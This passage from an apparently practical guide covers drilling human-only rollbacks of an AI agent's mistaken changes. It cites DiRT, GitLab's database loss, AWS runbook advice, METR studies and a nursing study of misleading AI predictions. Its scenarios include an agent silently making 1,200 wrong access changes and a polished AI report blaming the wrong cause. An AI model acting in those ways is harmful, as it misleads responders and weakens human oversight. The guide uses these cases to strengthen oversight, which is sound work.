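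Concern about spoiling the test should not stop anyone from using AI for a rescue, but the record must then separate what the people did from what the AI did. Suppose the four people stop after 3 hours and the agent finishes the repair in 10 minutes. An entry that reads "restored in 3 hours 10 minutes" would give the correct recovery time for the service but wrongly suggest that the people completed the rollback. The record should give the time they stopped, the reason, the steps they had finished, the AI tools that were turned back on and what each one did. The test still provides useful evidence about the steps the people finished.

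### Announced and unannounced withdrawal

Official guidance differs on how much warning to give. Grance and colleagues say that the people operating the systems in a test should hear about it well in advance. ONC recommends that hospitals hold at least one unannounced drill a year for the loss of electronic health records. These recommendations are for different kinds of test, and taking AI tools away with warning tests something different from taking them away without it.

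An announced test shows whether people can do the rollback when they have had time to prepare. With a week's notice, they can reread the runbook, check their passwords and find the database console they haven't opened in months. A team that fails under those conditions doesn't need a harder test yet. An unannounced test shows whether people can do the rollback on an ordinary night, but it carries more risk. The organizers can't warn everyone whose work depends on the AI tools, and staff may mistake the missing tools for the fault they are supposed to fix.

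The company could reasonably announce the first test in full. For later tests, it could announce the rules and a period of several weeks but keep the date and the fault secret from participants. The owners of the affected services would know the date, and participants would learn at the start that the AI is off deliberately.

### Help that arrives before the test

Blocking AI during the exercise doesn't remove the help people got from it earlier. An engineer who knows the date might ask an AI assistant to explain the restore procedure the day before, then bring notes to the exercise. The biology trial barred participants from studying the tasks outside their scheduled sessions, with or without AI.

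A better rule than banning all notes is to allow any material people would have if the fault happened unexpectedly, since they may consult whatever they like in a real rollback. This rule allows notes that a colleague reviewed months ago and stored with the runbook, even if an AI drafted them. It also allows the agent's backout plan, which people are trying to follow. It excludes notes that an engineer made yesterday for the exercise, though the company can add them to the runbook for next time if they prove useful.

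An AI-written summary can also stay on a screen, in an incident ticket or in the team's chat history. If participants read there that the 2 a.m. snapshot is the last good one, they no longer have to make one of the hardest decisions themselves. The organizers can avoid this by starting with new browser sessions and a new ticket, and by searching the shared channels for anything an AI posted about the practice fault. They shouldn't delete material that would exist in a real incident, such as an agent's log of its own changes, which may be available to people even when the agent is suspended.

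Memory is harder to deal with than network access, because someone who watched the agent rehearse the rollback may remember which records it left for people to examine. Grance and colleagues advise that specialists who helped design a test, and so know its details, should not take part in it, though they can observe or collect data. The same rule makes sense for anyone who has seen an agent solve the practice fault. If the company has too few qualified people to leave anyone out, it can change the snapshot and the affected records so that the remembered answer is wrong, although the general method will still be familiar.

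### People who would rather not work without AI

These tests assume that people agree to take part. Becker and colleagues found in early 2025 that the programmers in their study took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. One programmer said they probably wouldn't join another study, because they didn't want to go without AI on half of their work. Becker and colleagues' employer, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, began a second experiment in August 2025. METR (2026) reported that this reluctance had become common enough to make the new results unreliable.

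The second experiment had 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and covered more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR then randomly assigned it to be done with or without AI. An increased share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said in surveys that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way.

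The returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger because the people and tasks that would have shown the biggest savings were missing, but it can't say how much larger. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, and it had trouble timing developers who ran several agents at once.

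A drill that relies on volunteers will lose the people who rely most on AI, as METR's experiment did. Engineers who enjoy the command line will sign up, but a colleague who has asked an agent to do every restore this year will not. If service owners choose which rollback to practice, they will probably pick one with a clear plan. In METR's experiment, such gaps made AI look less useful than it probably was. In a drill, they would make the staff look better able to manage without AI than they are, and the company might learn nothing about the people who will be on call when a change goes wrong.

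METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants don't choose. These remedies suit a drill well because its organizers can pick a date from the on-call schedule, test whoever is on duty, choose the rollback themselves and pay for the extra hours. Grance and colleagues note that exercises may need to be mandatory for designated staff. AMC PSO's *EHR Downtime*, guidance from a US patient-safety organization, says that all clinicians should take part in a drill for the loss of health records, and that drills should cover various times and locations.

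Compulsory drills may tempt reluctant people to use AI secretly, which makes the breach log more important. The organizers should also record everyone who declined, left early or didn't finish, because leaving them out of the results would bring the bias back. A refusal doesn't show that someone can't do the rollback. The developers in METR's study mostly described working without AI as slow and unpleasant, and an engineer who says the same may still restore 1,200 records in time.

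## Tabletop exercises, game days and disaster-recovery tests

Once a company has decided what "without AI" means, it can rehearse a rollback in several ways, from talking through the steps to performing a real restore. More realistic rehearsals expose more faults, but they take longer to prepare and can cause damage. It therefore makes sense to start with the simplest ones and fix the faults they expose before trying more realistic ones.

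Grance and colleagues distinguish exercises from tests. In an exercise, people respond to a simulated emergency, away from the organization's everyday systems, to find out whether a plan would work. In a test, they check whether a system works under conditions as close to normal operation as possible, using results they can count or time. Their guide covers tabletop exercises, in which people only talk, and functional exercises, in which they carry out their duties in a simulated environment.

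For a rollback, the options in rough order of increasing realism are a tabletop exercise, a walkthrough at the real consoles, a rehearsal on a copy, a game day and a disaster-recovery test. In Grance and colleagues' terms, a rehearsal on a copy is a functional exercise and a disaster-recovery test is a test. A game day can be either, depending on whether the organizers put the fault into a live system. Companies use these names loosely, so a report that a team "did a game day" is of little use without a description of what the team did.

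### Tabletop exercises

The organizers of a tabletop exercise bring a scenario, a list of questions and copies of the plan. A facilitator leads the discussion, and a data collector writes down what people say. Grance and colleagues allow two to eight hours for operations staff and suggest that senior managers have their own session before the two groups meet. They also advise keeping the scenario short, because participants tend to spend their time picking a long one apart. Afterwards, the facilitator asks what went well, where people need more training and which parts of the plan need updating. The answers go into a written report with recommendations, and someone is assigned to act on them.

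A tabletop exercise can show that nobody knows who may order a rollback, that two people each expect the other to call the supplier, or that the only copy of the plan is on a website that requires the agent's login. It can also reveal policy disagreements early enough to settle them. But it can't show whether a password works, whether a snapshot exists or how long a command takes, because participants describe the system as they believe it to be.

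It is also easy to run a tabletop exercise that tests nothing. Donohue, a security researcher, told Hurley, a reporter for IT Brew, that most people run tabletops because they have heard it's a good idea, and finish with no measurable outcome. Foard, who directs exercises at the consulting firm Booz Allen, wants measurable objectives, such as practicing the documented procedures while noting every improvised action. For a human-only rollback, the objective could be for participants to name the person, the account and the source of information for every step, without relying on an AI for any of them.

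### A human-only tabletop for the 1,200 records

The invented company could hold a two-hour tabletop on its repaired plan. The plan uses a saved list of old values and a fixed script, and falls back on the 2 a.m. snapshot if the list is incomplete. The four people on call take part, each with paper copies of the plan and the on-call list. The facilitator moves the scenario's clock forward in jumps so that the discussion covers most of the 4 hours.

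| Session time | Scenario clock | The facilitator announces | The facilitator asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Not started | All AI is off and the agent is under suspension. Existing fixed scripts may run. | Does anyone need something that isn't on paper? |
| 0:10 | 0:00 | Customers report the wrong access. The agent changed 1,200 records across 40 services in 20 minutes. | Who leads, who can order a rollback, and what happens first? |
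| 0:30 | 0:30 | Nobody can open the agent's log. | How do you know which records the agent changed? |
| 0:50 | 1:15 | The script has run, but one service accepts access changes only from the agent's account. | Who else can correct that service? |
| 1:10 | 2:00 | Customers have kept buying and canceling since the snapshot. The script has left 120 records for people. | What should each of these records contain? |
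| 1:30 | 3:30 | The 120 records took 3 minutes each. | How will you check all 40 services in the time left? |
| 1:40 | Stopped | The exercise is over. | What would have stopped you? |

When the log becomes unavailable, the team should turn to the saved list. If nobody knows where it is, that finding alone justifies the exercise. The facilitator can then ask how the team knows the list is complete. One way to check is to compare the snapshot with the current records and look for differences that neither the list nor a customer's order explains.

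Somebody will probably suggest using the agent's key to get around the credential problem. The facilitator should ask who can retrieve the key, whether suspending the agent revoked it and who would approve its use. A better answer would be to call an administrator who has her own account on that service and whose phone number somebody has tested. If the team can only suggest reinstating the agent, the company doesn't yet have a human-only rollback for that service.

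Restoring the whole snapshot would be quicker than examining 120 records, but it would erase the new customer changes. The facilitator can hand out five printed records, including one with conflicting payment entries, and ask two pairs of participants to decide separately what each record should contain. If the pairs disagree, the rule in the plan is not clear enough.

By the last announcement, the team has 30 minutes left. If four people split the checks, each would have ten services and 3 minutes per service, including logging in. The team may decide to start checking earlier, while some members are still working on the 120 records.

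The data collector records the answer to each question, who gave it and whether it came from the plan or from memory. When someone says they would ask an AI assistant, the facilitator replies that it is unavailable, and the data collector notes what the person wanted to know. These notes are particularly useful because they list facts that people now get from an AI and may not find in the runbook.

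The organizers could make the exercise harder by handing out a misleading AI-written report. In TV Tech's *The Broadcast Fault Drill That Keeps New Engineers Ready to Go Live*, Tsipursky, a behavioral scientist, proposes a 40-minute tabletop for broadcast engineers in which a polished AI report attributes the fault to a clock failure, although the clock readings look healthy. The trainee has to choose three measurements that would distinguish between the possible causes. A senior engineer then scores the evidence, the trainee's restraint, the decision to call for help and the checks after recovery. A trainee who says "I do not know yet" while narrowing down the fault gets more credit than one who confidently restarts a core device. Tsipursky gives no results from running this drill, but the idea suits the invented company, whose version of the report could recommend the wrong snapshot.

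### Walkthroughs at the real consoles

In a walkthrough, the on-call staff sit at their own computers, with the AI tools switched off, and go through the plan without executing it. They log in, open each screen, find the snapshot and the saved list, and write each command in a text file. An observer records every failed login, every missing permission and how long each item took to find. Unlike a cold-reader check, the walkthrough covers everyone on call and checks their access.

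A hands-on exercise would probably expose faults that a team wouldn't think to mention in a meeting. A password may have expired, or the security code for the emergency account may go to a former employee's phone. The database console may have moved, so that the plan's directions no longer lead to it.

A walkthrough can't show that the script works or that the services will accept the corrected records. It can also leave people wrongly confident about their permissions, since an engineer who can open a customer's record may discover only during a rollback that she isn't allowed to change it. The observer can reduce this risk by checking each account's permissions or asking everyone to change and restore a test customer's record.

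### Rehearsals on a copy

For a rehearsal, the organizers make a copy of the system, load the fault into it and ask the team to do the whole rollback. The invented company would need a copy of the access records and the 40 services, with the agent's 1,200 wrong changes and a realistic number of legitimate ones. Because the organizers built the copy, they know what every record should contain at the end and can count the team's mistakes exactly, which is rarely possible after a real incident.

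Grance and colleagues describe the staff needed for a functional exercise. Controllers run it from a separate room, data collectors watch the participants, and simulators play people who aren't there, such as a supplier. The controllers work from a list of timed messages, with the sender, recipient, means of delivery and exact text of each. One example is a message that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive 3 hours late. The controllers also record when they send each message, so they can later tell whether a team responded late because it was slow or because the message was sent late.

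Suppose the invented company's team did well in the tabletop, and everyone agreed to run the script, divide up the remaining 120 records and check the services. On the copy, the script might stop at the 700th record because of an unexpected character, and the team might not know whether it is safe to run it again. Two people might open the same record, and one might overwrite the other's correction. Some services might keep a customer's old access for an hour after a successful repair, so the team would conclude that the repair had failed.

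In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator can declare a rollback script finished without anyone running it. Even participants who are honest and forget nothing will discuss only the failures they have imagined. A running system can produce others.

The data collectors should save the commands, the error messages, the times and the final state of every record. Repeating the rehearsal with different records after repairing the script will show whether the repair was sufficient. The result applies to the live system only to the extent that the copy resembles it.

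### Game days and Google's DiRT

On a game day, the organizers introduce a real fault into a live or realistic system, and the staff have to notice, diagnose and repair it. The organizers need a way to reverse the fault, a limit on how far it may spread and someone watching throughout. They record the alarms and messages as well as the repair, because the team may spend most of its time finding out what has happened. A game day can reveal connections between systems and teams that nobody knew about, but only those that the chosen fault affects. A company also won't deliberately cause the worst faults on a live service.

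Google's engineers founded DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing), one of the best-known programs of this kind, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012), an account from inside Google, describes an annual company-wide exercise that lasts several days and involves hundreds of engineering and operations staff. The organizers break live systems and bar critical staff, experts and leaders from taking part, so that the remaining people have to manage without them.

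One exercise simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The organizers took down a data center that held many internal systems. Some teams had planned to move their services to their own workstations, but those plans failed because the organizers had disconnected the campus too. The outage also broke the login systems in ways that many people hadn't expected and locked most teams out of their workstations.

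Several of the failures involved people and procedures. Offices elsewhere had to take over on-call duty, but redirecting the alarms to them depended on a system that was down. A system for tracking approvals moved successfully to another site but was useless there, because all the critical approvers were in Mountain View and only they could appoint others. During a simulated power failure at a data center, staff needed to buy a lot of diesel fuel but couldn't find the emergency spending procedure, and an employee offered to put the six-digit bill on his own credit card.

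In Google's first DiRT exercise, exactly one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next exercise, more than 100 people found the plan, and the organizers learned that the line held only 40 callers. Repeating the drill coincided with a large improvement in one simple skill and exposed a capacity limit that would have stayed hidden with only one caller.

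Krishnan admits that DiRT caused accidental outages and in some cases lost revenue. To limit the damage, a technical team from several parts of the company reviews every test, each test has a plan for reversing it, and experts in a command center can step in. Owners who already know their service would fail can say so in advance and skip the test, but they can't skip it by saying the service would pass. This rule would work well for tests of human-only rollbacks, since a team that knows it depends on an agent could say so and spend the time fixing its rollback plan.

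The account comes from an insider and includes no measure of whether Google recovered faster from real disasters. After Hurricane Sandy, Krishnan told Network Computing that the storm "corrected a lot of our assumptions", so even these exercises had left some wrong ones in place. DiRT wasn't designed to test work without AI, but it offers a way to do so, because people rely on an agent that does every restore much as they rely on an expert whom everybody calls. The invented company could suspend the agent, leave out the engineer who looks after it and give a few test customers the wrong access on the live system. Google started small, with individual teams testing failures of their own services, and some of its early tests were not very useful.

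### An air unit without digital communications

The 139th Operations Group of the Missouri Air National Guard, which flies C-130 transport aircraft, held an exercise called Operations Goes Dark on 12–15 May 2025. *Missouri Airmen Go Analog in Cyber Attack Simulation* (Crane, 2025) reports that crews and support staff worked without the internet, GPS, telephones or networked printers to simulate the aftermath of a cyberattack. *This National Guard unit went completely analog to simulate a cyber attack* (Task & Purpose) reports that the organizers cut the internet for hours at a time on the first two days and completely on the last two.

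The crews planned flights on printed maps. They couldn't look up wind forecasts, so they used flight times that assumed no wind and measured the real wind in flight. Without GPS, they flew over known landmarks to correct the drift in the aircraft's navigation system. They looked for light signals from the control tower and used agreed visual signals to decide whether it was safe to drop cargo. On the ground, runners carried sticky notes half a mile across the base.

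The two aircraft completed all four of their airdrops, and the squadron's commander told Crane that there had been "no real degradation to our mission". But Hutchison, the pilot who planned the exercise, told Task & Purpose that using runners slowed everything down and that a message such as a takeoff time could change as it passed from person to person. Everyone had learned in training to navigate by clock, map and landmarks, but most hadn't done it for a long time, which he called "kind of a shocking revelation".

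These accounts are compatible because a unit can complete its mission but take much longer to do it, though neither source gives the times. The squadron's drop may still succeed if it is an hour late, but the invented company would fail if it took 5 hours to correct every record. A rollback exercise should therefore report both whether the team finished and how long it took.

The organizers made sensible exceptions, keeping real emergency communications and having air traffic controllers stay alert for civilian aircraft nearby. The rest of the base didn't take part, which the unit's safety chief saw as a limitation to fix next time. A company has the same problem if its support desk keeps an AI assistant while its operations team works without one. The exercise tested the loss of communications and navigation, with no AI involved, so it supports the method of withdrawing tools during real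 work but can't predict how engineers would perform.

### Disaster-recovery tests and GitLab's lost database

In a disaster-recovery test, staff restore data or services from backups or at a standby site. The organizers provide the real backups and a safe place to restore them. They record what was recovered, how old the data was, how long the restore took and whether the restored system passed its checks. The test can reveal backups that are missing, damaged or slow to restore. It usually begins with an instruction to restore a particular system, so it may not show whether people would have diagnosed the fault or chosen the right backup themselves.

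GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, had not done such a test before an outage that showed its value. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how the main database came under heavy load one evening and the standby copy fell behind. Engineers tried to rebuild the standby, but the copying command waited silently. A colleague who wasn't there knew this was normal, but the runbook didn't mention it. At about 23:30 UTC, an engineer who meant to empty the standby's data directory emptied the main database's directory by mistake. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two of noticing, but it had already removed about 300 gigabytes.

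On paper, the company had several ways to recover:

- A daily backup was supposed to go to cloud storage, but the storage was empty. The backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been stopping with an error. It sent warnings by email, which the receiving mail server rejected.
- The standby database was no use because engineers had already wiped it during the repair.
- GitLab had never turned on disk snapshots for its database servers, since it assumed that the other methods were enough.
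- A different kind of daily snapshot supplied the staging system, where engineers test changes. The latest automatic one was almost 24 hours old.

An engineer had happened to take an extra snapshot at about 17:20 that day for a load test. GitLab used that snapshot, which reduced the loss to about six hours of changes. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the staging system used cheap, slow disks. The staging copy also lacked customers' webhooks (settings that notify other programs when something happens), so engineers recovered those from a second copy. GitLab estimated that it permanently lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and about 700 user accounts.

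If GitLab had held a tabletop exercise the day before, its engineers could have truthfully described a daily backup, a standby server and a daily snapshot, and they would have sounded well prepared. Trying to restore the daily backup would have revealed the empty storage, and timing a restore from staging would have revealed the slow disks. According to the postmortem, nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. For the invented company, an 18-hour copy would exceed the 4-hour limit however skilled the people on call were.

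GitLab now tests much more often. Its recovery policy says it restores its main application databases automatically every day and checks the result with queries. Every hour, it restores a randomly chosen disk snapshot that holds customers' code. It also holds quarterly game days and records how long each procedure takes and how much data it would lose. The automatic restores would catch an empty backup quickly, but even after a year of successful restores, a company might have nobody on call who knows how to start one manually.

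### AWS's advice on runbooks for agent failure

In *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, AWS advises companies to rank the processes that depend on AI agents by how much harm their loss would cause, then write break-glass (emergency) runbooks for the highest-ranked ones. Each runbook should contain the steps for doing the work manually, the credentials, the main and backup contacts, the expected completion time and the conditions for returning to the agent.

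According to AWS, the most common and most dangerous mistake is storing a runbook on a system that depends on the failed agent infrastructure. AWS recommends storage that doesn't depend on the agents, plus offline copies for the people on call. It also warns against procedures that only one or two people can carry out.

The guidance calls for clear triggers so that operators don't waste time debating whether to take over. It suggests switching to manual work when the agent's error rate stays above 50 percent for 15 minutes, or when the whole agent infrastructure is unavailable for 5 minutes. Neither trigger would have worked in the invented company, where the agent made its wrong changes without reporting any errors. The company also needs a trigger based on effects, such as a certain number of customers whose access doesn't match their payments.

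AWS recommends that operators practice with a tabletop exercise every quarter, in which they walk through the runbook without executing it, and a full drill twice a year in a non-production environment. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* describes five levels of organizational maturity, with tabletops at the third level and full drills, plus runbook updates based on their findings, at the fourth.

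AWS, which runs a great many systems and also sells agents, gives sensible advice but doesn't show that it works. It doesn't compare companies that follow the schedule with companies that don't, or explain why it chose quarterly and twice-yearly intervals. Its claim that full drills "catch everything tabletop exercises miss" is too strong, because a non-production drill that restores made-up data could miss an empty backup store like GitLab's.

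### When a full rehearsal isn't possible

A copy always differs from the live system, sometimes for good reasons. GitLab removed the webhooks from its staging database so that tests wouldn't send real notifications to customers' programs, but this left the copy incomplete when engineers needed it for recovery. Krishnan recommends an isolated environment for tests that nobody has tried before, but warns that its settings may differ significantly from those of the live system. Before the exercise, the organizers should write down the known differences, including the amount of data, the speed of the disks, the permissions and any missing connections to suppliers. They can then consider whether each difference would make the real rollback harder. If the copy holds a tenth of the records, a fast restore is weak evidence that the real one would meet the 4-hour limit.

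Some rollbacks can't be rehearsed in full without repeating the harm. The invented company would have to give 1,200 real customers the wrong access before it could practice correcting it. Compensating actions are also hard to practice, because a practice refund moves real money and a practice apology email confuses whoever receives it. The company can rehearse these steps up to the last action, then send the refund to a test account and the email to its own staff. It can also practice the complete rollback on a few employee accounts. These substitutes would test the permissions and the procedure, but not the volume of work or the customers' reaction.

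Grance and colleagues point out that organizations often test as part of ordinary operations, such as restoring a backup or replacing a failed part, and that this is usually cheaper and less disruptive than a separate test. Small rollbacks could serve as tests in the same way. If an agent makes a minor mistake on a quiet morning and the company can tolerate several hours of delay, the people on call could undo it themselves while the agent is paused. They would be working on a real fault, with the real system, permissions and customer changes.

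## Measuring how long people take to restore the system

A company that wants to compare the recovery time measured in a rehearsal with its recovery time objective (RTO) has to decide beforehand when timing starts and stops. Two observers can time the same rollback and report 40 minutes and 3 hours if one times only the script that the engineer runs and the other times from when customers lose access until somebody has checked that they have it back.

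### Starting and stopping the clock

The invented company's recovery time objective (RTO) limits how long its customers suffer a disruption, so the clock should start when the first customer has the wrong access. Starting it at the first complaint would leave out the time customers were affected before anyone complained, and starting it when an engineer answers the alarm would also leave out the time needed to reach her.

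In a rehearsal on a copy, the organizers know when the fault began because they load it themselves. After a real incident, somebody has to find that time in the agent's log or the database's record of changes. The agent took 20 minutes to change the 1,200 records, so measuring from its last change could leave out 20 minutes of disruption.

The clock runs until every final check in the plan has passed. In the invented company, these checks are the script's count of wrong records and the test logins.

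The clock also keeps running if the repair causes a second fault. Reed, in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk on automation and AI in incidents, describes a team that asked an AI to copy a missing feature from a service written in the language Java to one written in Go. The new code had no automated tests, the team knew too little Go to review it properly, and it caused another incident. Reed, who coordinates incident response at the financial company Chime, thinks this made the original incident two to three times longer, though he admits he can't prove it. If the team had logged two separate incidents, each would have looked shorter than the disruption customers experienced.

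Some teams won't finish. If the organizers stop a rehearsal after 4 hours, they should record "more than 240 minutes" and keep it with the other results.

### Timing the repaired plan

Suppose the invented company rehearses its corrected plan on a copy of the system. Every AI tool is turned off, but staff may use the fixed script. An observer records when each phase ends.

| Phase | Ends when | Minutes | Running total |
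|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | An engineer confirms that customers have the wrong access | 15 | 15 |
| Deciding | The person in charge orders the rollback and chooses the method | 20 | 35 |
| Gaining access | The team has working accounts and the saved list of old values | 25 | 60 |
| Executing | The script finishes and lists the records it left alone | 40 | 100 |
| Reconciling | People have corrected the last of those records | 45 | 145 |
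| Verifying | The last check passes | 35 | 180 |

The rollback takes 180 minutes, within the 4-hour limit. The time to reconcile 120 records, shared among four people, matches the earlier estimate of 90 seconds a record. For verification, a script takes 5 minutes to look for wrong records, and each person takes 30 minutes to check ten services.

The observer can take many of these times from login records, command histories and the team's chat, which are more reliable than memory. She should also record how many people took part. Eight people who finish in 180 minutes use twice as much labor as four who finish in the same time, and the company has only four on call.

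A rehearsal probably underestimates how long people take to notice a problem, because participants are awake, at their desks and expecting something to go wrong. The company can check the rehearsal figure against past incidents by measuring how long each bad change was live before an engineer responded.

Real repairs also don't always follow the phases in order. In slides for a conference of reliability engineers, Allspaw (2024) questions whether most incidents follow the textbook sequence of detecting, diagnosing, mobilizing, resolving and learning. In his sketch of a real incident, people notice something abnormal, watch it, look at other things and realize it is getting worse before they work out what to do.

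It is safer to log events as they happen and sort them into phases afterwards. If the script stops halfway and the team has to choose another method, the time they spend choosing counts as deciding, even though execution had already begun. If two people start verifying while two others are still reconciling, the observer should count each minute only once, under the phase that is delaying the finish, so that the phases don't add up to more time than passed.

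### Why the script's 40 minutes are misleading

The script accounts for only 22 percent of the 180 minutes. The four phases from gaining access to verifying take 145 minutes, so the team must begin them within 95 minutes of the fault. The Claude outage of 3 September lasted almost twice that long. A manager who hears that "the rollback takes 40 minutes" might think that the team can wait 3 hours and 20 minutes for an AI provider to recover before it starts work by hand.

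Timing the script alone can also lead the company to improve the wrong thing. Making the script run twice as fast would save 20 minutes. Testing the emergency accounts every month might save nearly as much, by ensuring that nobody has to spend 25 minutes getting in.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, many customers lost access to Microsoft's Exchange Online email service and to other Microsoft 365 services that depend on it. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that Exchange Online uses to receive connections. The defect was exposed when three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced the servers' capacity, Teams chat and meeting traffic had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak.

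The timeline below also draws on two summaries of the final report, El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). The change that contained the defect had been running since July without trouble. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect, partly because they used older machines with fewer processor cores.

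| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since impact began |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the gateways that Exchange Online uses | 15 h 13 min before |
| 12 November, 16:20 | Customers begin to lose service | 0 |
| 12 November, 19:20 | Microsoft has established that the problem is the number of unavailable servers, not a surge in traffic | 3 h |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers reverse the faulty change on part of the capacity | 15 h |
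| 13 November, 16:10 | The impact on customers ends | 23 h 50 min |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved | 35 h 55 min |

The choice of stopping point changes the measured recovery time by 12 hours here. Microsoft spent those hours monitoring the service and clearing the backlog of email. Most news reports gave the shorter time, but a company that required every delayed message to arrive before counting the service as restored would need a later stopping point.

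Reverting the code was only part of the repair. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* summarizes a post in which Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, gave several reasons for the slow recovery. Microsoft's usual methods could not quickly reverse a change that was several months old, so engineers had to write an update to restore the earlier code. Its automated recovery processes were not designed for such a broad failure. Whenever a server came back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed it and it stopped responding again.

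Engineers therefore worked on groups of servers. According to El Cronista, each server needed five steps:

1. Take it out of service.
2. Restart it from its failed state.
3. Apply the update.
4. Restart it again.
5. Return it to the pool.

Only the third step reverted any code. Timing that step alone would have left out the isolation, the restarts, and the hours engineers spent finding the cause and writing the update.

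Coordination was difficult too. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats. In an internal memo, corporate vice president Amanda Silver described the response as a "fog of war" because diagnostic information was scattered across several tracking systems. Microsoft has since set a target of resolving incidents within an hour.

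Microsoft found that neither a cyberattack nor AI tooling had caused the outage. The company needed 23 hours and 50 minutes to restore service with whatever tools it had. This single case wasn't a human-only test, since none of these accounts describes Microsoft taking AI tools away from its engineers.

### Comparing people with and without AI

The company can compare a human-only time with its RTO without knowing how fast anyone would be with AI. But it may also want to know how much time its people lose when the AI is off. Last month's AI-assisted rollback and this month's drill probably involved different faults and different people on duty, so comparing their times would be the easiest approach but could mislead.

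A better comparison uses two practice faults that are about equally hard. In the invented company, faults A and B could each have 1,200 wrong records across 40 services and the same number of later changes and awkward cases, but affect different customers. The organizers can try both faults on people who won't take part in the test to check that neither is much harder.

Silatani's *Incident Groundhog Day* describes an experiment in which twenty incident managers separately faced the same simulated incident at a fictitious online retailer, so differences in their responses couldn't come from differences in the fault. This design works for comparing people with one another, but a team tested both with and without AI needs a second fault, because it will remember how it solved the first.

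Each team then works once with AI and once without it. Four teams are enough to cover every combination of fault and order:

| Team | First drill | Second drill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fault A with AI | Fault B without AI |
| 2 | Fault A without AI | Fault B with AI |
| 3 | Fault B with AI | Fault A without AI |
| 4 | Fault B without AI | Fault A with AI |

The order of the drills matters because people get faster with practice. Let H be a team's time without AI and A its time with AI, both before any practice, and let p be the minutes that practice saves in the second drill. A team that starts with AI shows a difference of H − p − A, which makes working without AI look too fast. A team that starts without AI shows H − (A − p), or H − A + p, which makes it look too slow. The average of the two is H − A, so the practice effect cancels out.

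The effect of practice cancels out only if practice saves the same time in both orders. A team that starts with AI may see the assistant explain the restore procedure and then use that knowledge in its human-only drill. A gap of several weeks between drills would help but wouldn't make the team forget everything. The organizers can check for this problem by comparing the human-only times of teams that started with AI and teams that started without it. If the teams that started with AI are much faster, even after allowing for ordinary practice, using only each team's first drill is safer, although it halves the data.

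A company with a single on-call team can alternate the conditions over a series of drills, with a new fault each time. The result will describe that team rather than engineers in general, which may be all the company needs.

The organizers should report the times as well as their ratio. Taking three times as long without AI could mean 30 minutes instead of 10, which the invented company could easily tolerate, or 6 hours instead of 2, which would miss the limit. A much smaller ratio can still be serious, since a team that takes 3 hours 30 minutes with AI and 4 hours 30 minutes without it is only 29 percent slower but misses the limit.

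A speed ratio can also cover only a small part of the job. Grafana Labs, a monitoring company, says in *A tale of two incident responses* that its AI assistant found the cause of a fault 3.5 times faster than its on-call team. This is a vendor's account of one incident. In the invented company, finding the cause would be only part of noticing and deciding, which take 35 of the 180 minutes. The fixed script would take 40 minutes with or without AI.

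### When the AI gives the wrong diagnosis

Comparing people's performance with and without AI can hide a large difference between the effects of correct and incorrect AI advice. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* mentions research in which people did substantially better than usual with correct AI recommendations and significantly worse with misleading ones. The article gives no numbers and takes the claim from Uptime Labs, Silatani's company, which cites Reed.

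The evidence behind this advice about software incidents comes from nursing. Reed's talk points to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an article by Morey, Rayo and Woods about their own experiment. They had published the original paper in *npj Digital Medicine* on 18 June 2025, according to TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), a notice from their university.

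Reed also attributes a study of programmers to the same researchers, but that study is the METR experiment by Becker and colleagues, which the article mentions in its introduction. Those programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down, which is a good reason to time a rollback with a clock instead of asking people afterwards how long it took.

In the nursing experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that each case included the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. Participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with an AI's percentage prediction that the patient would need emergency care, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. They rated their concern about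 each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for the emergency patients and low concern for the others.

Participants were 53 to 67 percent better at telling emergencies from non-emergencies than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when the predictions were most misleading. On this measure, a fall of 100 percent means they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger fall means they were more worried about the wrong patients.

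Participants handled some of these cases easily on their own but got them wrong after seeing a misleading prediction. Adding the notes to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the data in the notes contradicted the prediction. The notes alone had a similar but weaker effect. These results fit Reed's conclusion that AI is more useful in an incident for gathering data than for recommending an answer, but that conclusion has yet to be tested on engineers.

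People sometimes trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave AI predictions to professional radiologists and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two overlapped. A company therefore can't assume its engineers will behave like the nursing students.

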